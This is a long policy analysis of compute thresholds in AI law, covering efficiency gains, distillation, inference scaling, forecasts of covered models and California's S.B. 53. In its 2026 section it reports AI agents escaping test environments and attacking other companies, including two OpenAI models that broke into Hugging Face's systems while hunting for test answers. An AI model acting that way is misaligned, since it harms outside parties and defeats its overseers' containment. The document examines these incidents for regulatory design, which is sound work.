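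The American threshold becomes outdated at the same rate. If a capability needed 10^26 FLOP when California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, a developer could reach it with 10^25 by late 2027 if efficiency improves 3× a year. At 16× a year, 10^25 would already have been enough in July 2026. A legislature that wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to keep lowering its threshold, and the estimates differ too much to determine how fast.

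Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it, or at least to leave it alone. Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt to a capability, for instance by using AI to defend against attacks, so that a model that was once dangerous no longer is. A regulator also has limited staff, and each time it lowers the threshold it has more models to oversee.

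### Why the most capable models may stay above the line

Efficiency gains help the largest developers too. A company that learns to train a model with a third of the compute can save money or train a better model on the same budget, and according to Erben and colleagues, the industry has tended to choose the better model. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If efficiency also tripled each year, their effective compute would have grown 12- to 15-fold a year. By this argument, the first models with a new capability would stay well above the threshold.

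The delay before a capability becomes available below the threshold depends on how far above it the capability first appeared:

delay in years = log10(compute at first appearance ÷ threshold) ÷ log10(g)

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^26. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, it will take about 2.1 years before a model below the threshold can match that ability. If efficiency improves 60× a year, it will take less than seven months. A threshold of 10^25 doubles both periods. The regulator could use that time to study the ability and prepare defences, but a threshold cannot keep the ability out of smaller models indefinitely.

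This may be enough for a regulator who mainly wants early warning. Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, without trying to track a fixed level of capability over the years. But a regulator who wants to review every model that could help with an attack, whoever makes it, will miss more of them as the delay runs out.

Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that large developers may benefit more from efficiency gains than small ones. The team trained small language models with and without innovations from the past decade and compared how much compute each version needed. Most of the innovations helped only a little. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so some of those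 effects evidently overlap.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older type of network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). The team found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× to 29× as the performance target became harder to reach. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of 352×. A better balance between parameters and data adds a factor of 3.7×, and everything else adds 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two, which both depend on scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, progress over a similar period might have been only 20×.

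If this pattern holds for newer methods, the simple decay formula overstates how fast small training runs catch up, and limits on the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains, because developers could neither discover nor use improvements that work only at scale. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the Epoch AI essay points out that the conclusion requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not run experiments on better data or post-training, which probably explain why small runs catch up so fast in MIRI's figures. Small developers may still gain a great deal from other companies' models, even if they gain little from new architectures.

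Their results also show a difficulty with writing effective compute into law. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant advantage of about 2× when compared with an ordinary transformer. A law based on effective compute would therefore have to name the reference method, and that choice could decide whether a model was covered.

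### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

The argument that the best models will stay above the threshold assumes that developers keep turning efficiency gains into larger training runs, which they do not always do. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released only months earlier. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, where additional compute was bringing larger gains, and expected the next generation of models to use more compute again. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

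GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable than GPT-4.5, so a regulator that ranked the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The paper's average value of k implies that OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to gain those 0.56 points through larger runs alone. The values for the separate Llama families give multiples from 16 to about 106.

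Much of the improvement in that period came from reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Both the EU and California count this compute in principle, but the count understates its effect on performance. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much training compute. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the same proportions as DeepSeek's R1. The total is 10^25 FLOP, but on those tests the model might perform like a non-reasoning model trained with 8 × 10^25.

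Smaller experiments show that such gains can take little compute on a narrow task. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after additional training that used about 2% of the original compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. However, the small models did not become equally flexible in other subjects, and a dangerous task such as planning a complex attack probably requires more than one skill.

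In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended measuring only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Within a year, DeepSeek's figure of 20% had made that reason outdated. Their other reason has held up better. The scaling laws that justify using compute as a proxy describe pre-training, and no equally well-tested law covers the total of pre-training and fine-tuning compute.

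### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save even more compute. In an early example described in the Epoch AI essay, a language model called DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both main legal thresholds. DistilBERT is far smaller and older than the models these laws concern, so 3% is only a rough guide.

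The compute counts for some leading models may also leave out the compute used by a teacher model they learned from. The essay's author thinks there is "some chance" that OpenAI distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, partly from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 also learned from a larger model, its total would understate the compute behind it.

Distillation lets a developer reproduce abilities with relatively little compute, but somebody must first train a teacher model that has them. A threshold that covers the teacher therefore still gives the regulator a chance to examine a new ability before it spreads to student models. However, it places no duty on the students' developers, who may release their models with weaker safeguards.

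### Tools and long reasoning at use

Developers can improve a finished model without adding to its training compute by giving it tools and a memory, letting it work through a task in many steps, or allowing it more time to reason. All of these use inference compute, the computation used to run a model. On the index in MIRI's post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 41 when it answers directly and 50 when it reasons first.

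In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They lengthened the model's reasoning by making it continue whenever it would have stopped. Its score rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off because the model began to repeat itself. The test had only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers, and the pattern of a rise followed by a plateau is more informative than the exact scores.

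In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers improve their systems mainly by using more compute when people run them, rules based on training compute will stop identifying the most capable ones. The same model could be harmless at one level of inference compute and dangerous at another, with no change in its training compute. Ord distinguished this from inference that developers use during training, for example to generate reasoning from which the next model learns. Those gains become part of the model itself, so every user benefits from them without using that compute again.

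*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment that measured a hundredfold saving.

The usual reply to Ord is that training still limits what inference can add. Repeated attempts show why. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and the user can recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

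1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while a model that succeeds in one of every 100,000 has only a 0.1% chance. Inference compute can thus turn a weak ability into a fairly dependable one, but it helps much less when a model has almost no ability. Similarly, Erben and colleagues note that post-training seems to work well only after enough pre-training.

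The reply is sound for models far below the frontier. It is less reassuring for a model just under a threshold, which may be capable enough to succeed one time in 100. MIRI's author and his critic also disagree about how much protection the cost of inference offers. The author mentions a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which would deter hardly anyone. The critic answered that the cost of long reasoning can still be high enough to matter at the limit of what models can do, where the most worrying tasks are likely to be.

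A regulator that divided its threshold by one factor for better training methods and another for reasoning would count some of the gains twice. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the estimate of 6× a year already includes part of the benefit of longer reasoning. The yearly estimates also treat a model's performance as fixed at release, although a user with better tools or a larger budget can get more out of it later. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could rely on gains that add little to its counted compute.

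## Forecasting how many models and developers a value covers

As training methods improve, dangerous abilities can appear in models below a fixed threshold. More models also exceed the threshold as developers' budgets grow, and each one creates duties for a company and work for a regulator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both with 90% confidence.

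### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute the world will use for AI, including the compute for running finished models. They expect it to grow 4.1× a year, a weighted average of two estimates. The lower estimate, 3.4× a year, comes from a forecast of chip supply and of the share of chips used for AI, and they gave it three times as much weight. The higher estimate, 6.3× a year, is the growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models between 2017 and 2023. They also assume that 40% of all AI compute will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

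The next step is to estimate the size of each year's largest training run. Excluding one unusual year, the largest run has used between about 10% and 50% of all training compute in its year. For future years, the forecast draws this share at random from between 5% and 50%, with a typical value of about 16%.

To divide the compute among models of different sizes, they use a formula fitted to data from 2017 to 2023:

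A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that goes to models that size or smaller. In past years k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive 90% of the compute, models in the next factor-of-ten band down receive 9%, and so on. A program picks random model sizes in each band until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. It repeats the whole calculation 1,000 times with new random values.

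When k is 1, these assumptions reduce to a short formula:

new models above T in a year ≈ ln(M ÷ T) ÷ s

If the largest training run uses 16% of the year's training compute, a threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute covers about 14 new models a year. If the threshold stays fixed, the yearly count rises by about nine each time the largest run's compute quadruples.

The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

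| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total grows by more models each year but by a smaller percentage. At the top of the forecast range, the yearly additions rise from 37 to 105.

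A frontier-relative threshold, which rises with the largest run, covers a much steadier number of models. In the median forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This steadiness follows largely from the assumptions, because growth in compute cancels out of the formula when the threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest run. Past data support it only loosely. The actual number varied widely with no clear trend: 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

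Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 actual counts fell within the 90% ranges. That is a weak test, since they had used data from the same years to choose the method's settings.

### The assumptions that matter most

Kumar and Manning repeated the forecast with other settings. The results for the end of 2028 were:

| Change in assumptions | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
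|---|---|---|
| None | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| More compute for smaller models (k from 0.5 to 0.7) | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |
| 70% of compute for training from 2026 | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| Equal weight for both growth rates | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
| Largest run's share drawn evenly from 5% to 50% | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |

The figures in the 70% row may be wrong, because the paper prints the same ones for a different change, which sets the range for k to 0.7 to 0.9. They fit the change in training share better, so the mistake is probably in the table with the k range.

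Assuming that smaller models get more compute has the largest effect on the forecast, and it may be the most realistic change. The database includes only notable models, such as those with many users, many citations or a training cost above $1 million. It therefore misses many models far below the frontier, and lowering k is one way to allow for them. By 2028, 10^25 will be far below the frontier, so the median of 165 is probably too low. This problem affects the forecast for 10^26 less.

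The largest run's share of the year's compute has an even stronger effect at its extremes. The formula gives ten times as many models for a share of 5% as for a share of 50%. The share depends on how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier, which is hard to predict from past data.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) builds a separate forecast from investment in the largest training run, chip prices, training time and the number of notable models released each year. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A slump in investment would reduce the 2030 figure to 61, while a boom spread across many developers would raise it to 528. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement doesn't show that the database is complete.

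### The counts so far

The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 has already grown in the way these forecasts predict for higher thresholds. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above it in 2017, five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. By October 2024 there were 127, plus 94 that probably exceeded the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more, fewer than half of which met its criteria for notable models.

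Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, by June 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 34 for mid-2025. But they published the forecast in April, when the count was already about 30, so this match is little evidence of the forecast's accuracy in later years.

A count for the end of 2026 would be a much better test, since the forecast is 77 models with a range of 51 to 119. Epoch AI had not updated its list by late November 2026, and no newer public count seems to exist. Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 is not a count, but it is consistent with the forecast of 32 new models in 2026.

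Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch AI counted 33 models but could not rule out another 22, which would bring the total to 55. It had no numerical estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For many others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

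Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The forecast median for the end of 2025 was seven models above 10^26.

### Twelve developers

The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for more than half. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu have two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each.

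None of the 12 developers is an academic group. Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu are probably the smallest, though a company that can pay for a training run of this size is not small by most legal definitions. At least three, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, had published the weights (the trained parameters) of a model on the list. This matters in the EU because open-source models lose their exemptions from documentation duties once they count as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission.

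Small changes in the threshold can change how many developers it covers. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia have no model on the list with an estimate above 1.8 × 10^25. If the EU had doubled its threshold to 2 × 10^25, these four would have dropped out and the other eight would have stayed. Many estimates have errors of 2.2×, so an outsider cannot say with confidence which borderline companies the law covers.

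Few of the developers covered are European. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists 45 EU models above 10^23, but in the June 2025 list only two, both from Mistral, were above 10^25. The EU's heavier duties therefore fall mostly on non-European companies, some of which may not offer their largest models in Europe.

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves to future work. If each developer kept the 2025 average of 2.75 models, 165 models would mean 60 developers. If no new developers joined, the same 12 would have about 14 models each. The number of developers matters because publishing a safety framework is mainly a cost per company, while testing is a cost per model.

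Falling costs will probably bring in some new developers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If training costs fall at the same rate, a run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million to $10.4 million in 2024 will cost about $1.4 million to $2.1 million in 2028. Some universities and many ordinary companies could afford that. A run of 10^26 operations would still cost $14 million or more.

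### Whether Clark was right

Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it expected, and the 2025 counts allow a first check. The European Commission gave the clearest official expectation, a "handful of companies". In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) cited an estimate of 11 providers worldwide with models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's list two months later has 12.

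Clark was right that the number of companies would be more than a handful, but 12 by mid-2025 is hardly "far more", especially if some of them do not sell these models in the EU. The Commission seems not to have published an expected number of models to compare with the 33. Clark's guess that Mistral had passed the threshold also looks right, since Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large. But Epoch AI calculated that figure much as Clark did, from the reported training cost and a rental price for chips, so it adds little independent support.

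Article 52 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list could settle how many models are covered, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

### The regulator's workload

The European Commission receives a notification for each model above 10^25 and may also have to rule on a claim for exemption. At the median forecast, a notification would arrive about every 11 days in 2026 and every eight days in 2028.

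Kumar and Manning thought their forecast might overstate the EU's share, but two of their reasons have since weakened. They doubted whether video generators would count as general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines normally include them. They also thought the Act might not apply to models placed on the market before August 2025, but providers of those models must comply by August 2027. That deadline could bring a group of older models under supervision at once.

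Supervision continues after notification, so the regulator's workload depends on the total number of covered models as well as the yearly additions. If, to use invented figures, each new model took the regulator 300 hours and each model already covered took 100 hours a year, a threshold of 10^25 would require 14,100 hours in 2026 and 26,100 in 2028 at the median forecast. At 1,600 hours per employee, the staff would have to grow from about nine to 16. The number of new models per year rises by only half over that period, but the workload almost doubles because earlier models still need supervision. Withdrawing old models from sale would reduce the workload.

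A regulator would need about 10 employees in 2028 at the low end of the forecast and about 32 at the high end. It could hire for the median and prepare to expand. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 by 2028, the workload would be 14,900 hours, almost the same as in 2026 at 10^25. A tenfold increase in the threshold would therefore offset about two years of growth in the workload.

### How fast a threshold would have to rise

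Kumar and Manning's medians are 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. These figures suggest that a threshold rising tenfold every two years, or about 3.2× a year, would keep covering about 25 models.

The largest training runs have grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. A threshold that covers a constant number of models has to rise at the same rate as the largest runs, if compute stays equally concentrated among developers. The time it takes to rise tenfold is:

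months = 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. To keep pace, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, when the EU's duties began, would have to rise to 10^26 by January 2027.

Growth may slow. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and may reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If developers did not compensate with more chips, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6×, and a tenfold rise in the threshold would take 22 months. Chip supply is growing more slowly still, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can outpace this only while their share of the world's chips increases. At 2.5× a year, a tenfold rise would take two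 and a half years.

Spending on compute had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its research, puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. With cheaper chips, their compute would grow roughly 6× and 4.5× a year. These figures include compute for serving customers, so training runs may not be growing as fast.

The largest known training run has hardly grown. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than its estimate for Grok-3 in February 2025. Fivefold yearly growth over that period would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^27 operations. Developers may have trained models that large without disclosing their compute, or they may have used more of their compute for other purposes. Until the explanation is known, a legislature that wrote a fivefold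 yearly increase into law would risk raising the threshold above every model it meant to cover.

### A steady count and a rising risk

These forecasts can help a regulator set a threshold that matches its staff or limits the number of companies with duties. They also supply one input for the error-cost rule. Based on the median forecasts, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover 84 more models by the end of 2028. The forecasts use no information about what models can do, so they can't show how many of those 84 would be dangerous.

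A threshold raised to keep the regulator's workload constant can become less protective each year. If the threshold rises fivefold and training efficiency triples each year, then after two years the threshold is 25 times higher and each operation achieves nine times as much. A model just below the threshold would have 225 times the effective compute of a model just below it two years earlier. The regulator would have the same number of models to review, but developers could release far more capable models without review.

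## Checking the 10^26 line against the events of 2026

California's S.B. 53 has used a threshold of 10^26 operations since January 2026, so that year's events offer a first check on a compute threshold already in law. The state's Government Operations Agency completed a review of the law, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. The review reportedly finds that relying on 10^26 alone left serious incidents out of scope, such as the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

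That finding comes from a second-hand account and still needs checking against the report's text. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release that announced the report, does not include it among the main proposals. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the recommendations in more detail, and none of them changes the compute threshold. The wording of S.B. 53 also suggests a different reason the law might have missed the breach.

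### What California's review proposed

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the review on 18 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how the state could make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". His order therefore already treated the law's definition of a reportable incident as too narrow.

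Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the agency recommends companies report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and send most reports within two days instead of 15. Companies would also tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share. Such a cap would limit how a company uses its computing power, while the 10^26 line applies to the amount that went into one model.

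Accounts of the report differ on who would have to comply. The governor's release says the new baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. The 10^26 line will matter much less if the standards apply to all AI companies. If they apply only to frontier companies, legislators will have to define "frontier" again, and keeping 10^26 would carry any gap in the present law into the new one.

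They cannot leave that decision to an official. In 2025 the bill's supporters narrowed it to answer opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly's analysis from that year, they dropped independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Ziosi and colleagues describe S.B. 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and the state checks those disclosures. They also want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. If the law is meant to produce evidence, setting the threshold too high means the state learns nothing about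 the models it leaves out, and so has less information for correcting the threshold.

Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer. One of the writers, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and spoke for the company when it welcomed the state's review. Another writer now works for the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

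### Whether compute kept the Hugging Face breach out of scope

The breach involved two OpenAI models, one public and one unreleased. An analysis by the California Assembly cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The models got into part of the company's production systems while looking for answers to a test. They also reached accounts on several other online services.

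S.B. 53 requires a report only when a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, is involved in a "critical safety incident". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage.

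No account of the breach mentions an injury or losses on that scale. The grounds based on injury and catastrophe therefore do not seem to apply, and lowering California's threshold to 10^25 or zero would not have changed that. Deception is harder to rule out. Models that break out of a test environment evade their developer's controls, but whether they also deceive the developer depends on what they do to hide the breakout.

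The table shows when the models' training compute would affect the answer.

| Training compute of the two models | Reportable under the present definition of an incident? | Reportable if every loss of control counts? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one above 10^26 | Only if that model deceived its developer | Yes |
| Neither above 10^26 | No | No, unless the threshold changes too |

OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either model. If at least one used more than 10^26 operations, only the narrow definition of an incident kept the breach out of scope. If neither did, the threshold excluded it too. The claim attributed to California's report is therefore at best a partial explanation. The models' compute still matters for the remedy, because a wider definition of an incident would not cover a similar breach involving only models below the threshold.

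It would not help much if OpenAI had trained another model above 10^26. The company would then be a "frontier developer" with its own duties, but the duty to report a loss of control applies to its frontier models. The unreleased model is treated no differently, because California's definition depends on training, not release.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these were at the frontier. If he is right, some of the leading models of 2026 were still below the threshold that no known model had reached in 2023.

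The California Legislature had expected a different gap. *California SB 53* (2025) contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. McCandlish was describing frontier models from one of the largest developers, the models the law was written for.

But his statement is weak evidence. He was giving the company's own account, without naming models or explaining how it counted compute. If Anthropic left out the compute for synthetic data or for models' attempts during reinforcement learning, some of the totals could be above 10^26 under a different counting rule. A model that learned from a larger Claude model might also perform at the frontier with a modest compute total, because the usual rules exclude the compute used to train the larger model. "Frontier" could mean the best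 model overall or the best at one kind of work.

If the statement is accurate, Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models exceeded 10^26. But S.B. 53 requires a transparency report only before a developer releases a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model trained below the threshold without a report, but would need one for a weaker model trained above it. A competitor with equally good methods and no model above 10^26 would have no duties under the law.

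EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports the case against a lower threshold, associates leading frontier models with about 10^27 operations. By that figure, a threshold of 10^25 looks a hundred times too low. The article gives no source or counting method for the figure, which is twice Epoch AI's largest public estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

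Both figures could still be right. Developers may train a few very large models and many smaller ones, and the 10^27 figure might apply only to the large ones or include work that Anthropic doesn't count. But a frontier model below 10^26 used less than a tenth of the compute that EconoTimes treats as typical. Anyone who argues that 10^25 is far below the frontier needs to specify which models they mean and how they counted the compute.

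McCandlish's statement also leaves open how far California would have to lower its threshold. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, and a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover a model at the first figure but not at the second. The choice of threshold also affects how many other models the law would cover. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 34 above 5 × 10^25. Halving the threshold would therefore add about 10 models, and lowering it to 10^25 would add 53.

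### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic set out its ideas for federal law in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. It later turned them into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, and a version reached the press from there. The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

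David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the draft on 17 October. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that compliance costs would help established companies, because large laboratories could absorb them more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

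On compute alone, "eventually" is right. If training costs have fallen in step with chip prices since 2024, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $3 million to $5 million in 2026, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. Sacks does not appear to have published a count of the start-ups affected, and Epoch AI's June 2025 list of 12 developers above 10^25 is too old to give a current count.

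Supporters of the lower value reply that the proposal's size criteria exempt small companies however much compute they use. This answers Sacks only if the exemption applies to every duty. Under California's law, only a "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, has to publish a safety framework. But every frontier developer has to publish transparency reports, report incidents and set up an internal channel for whistleblowers. A law built like California's but with a threshold of 10^25 would impose those lighter duties on any start-up that crossed it. A federal law that exempted small companies from every duty would spare those start-ups, but it would also leave a small company's dangerous model unexamined.

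Anthropic and Sacks both have money at stake. If at least one of Anthropic's models exceeds 10^26, the company has to meet such rules at either threshold, so the lower one would cost it relatively little and would extend the same duties to competitors with smaller models. Its draft would also override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says it wants any override to be narrow and to leave the states an important role. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in start-ups, and he has argued that small, focused models can put price pressure on the sellers of closed models. These interests are a reason to want the figures behind each argument, though they do not make either one wrong.

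*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues for restraint on grounds that depend less on start-ups. It warns that needless paperwork can bury information about real risks. This is a fair point about false positives, and the state would have to read whatever companies filed under a wider law. But a narrow law helps officials focus only if it covers the models that matter, and McCandlish's statement casts doubt on whether it does.

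Other critics think the draft is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that it keeps California's high bar for harm, so an event like the Hugging Face breach "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cimino confirms that Anthropic took the bar from California law and says it is probably time to reconsider it. But he also says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which closely describes the breach. If that clause works as he says, Mowshowitz's criticism applies to the draft's other powers but not to incident reporting.

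Mowshowitz regards the draft as a modified version of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill. He welcomes the draft's provision allowing a court to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, but considers the draft weaker overall. He compares the powers and duties in the two texts, which does not establish which models the FRONTIER Act covers. That bill's definitions still need to be checked before either side can cite it for or against 10^25.

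### What a few misses can and cannot prove

If even one of the Claude models McCandlish had in mind was at the frontier and below 10^26 under California's counting rule, the American threshold does not cover the whole frontier. Such a model would count as a miss for a law meant to prevent catastrophes only if it were also dangerous.

The events of 2026 do not show that any one model was both dangerous and trained with little compute. The Hugging Face breach shows that two models could do something dangerous, but their compute is unknown. McCandlish gave an upper limit on the compute of several models without saying whether any of them was dangerous. Dangerous models may well be falling outside California's law because of its threshold, but nobody has demonstrated this, and combining these two pieces of evidence would not do so.

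Even a confirmed list of dangerous models below 10^26 would not be enough to calculate the threshold's error rate. Suppose researchers found three. The threshold would miss half of all dangerous models if there were also three above it, but only a tenth if there were 27. The list would also not show how many harmless models the law covers. And incidents are a biased sample, because they come to light when a victim notices or a developer discloses them, and the most widely used models have the most opportunities to cause them.

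Misses below 10^26 are a reason to consider a lower threshold, but they do not show that it should be 10^25. The missed models might all have used more than 5 × 10^25, in which case a threshold at that level would have caught them. Or some might have used less than 10^25, and a 10^25 threshold would have missed those too.

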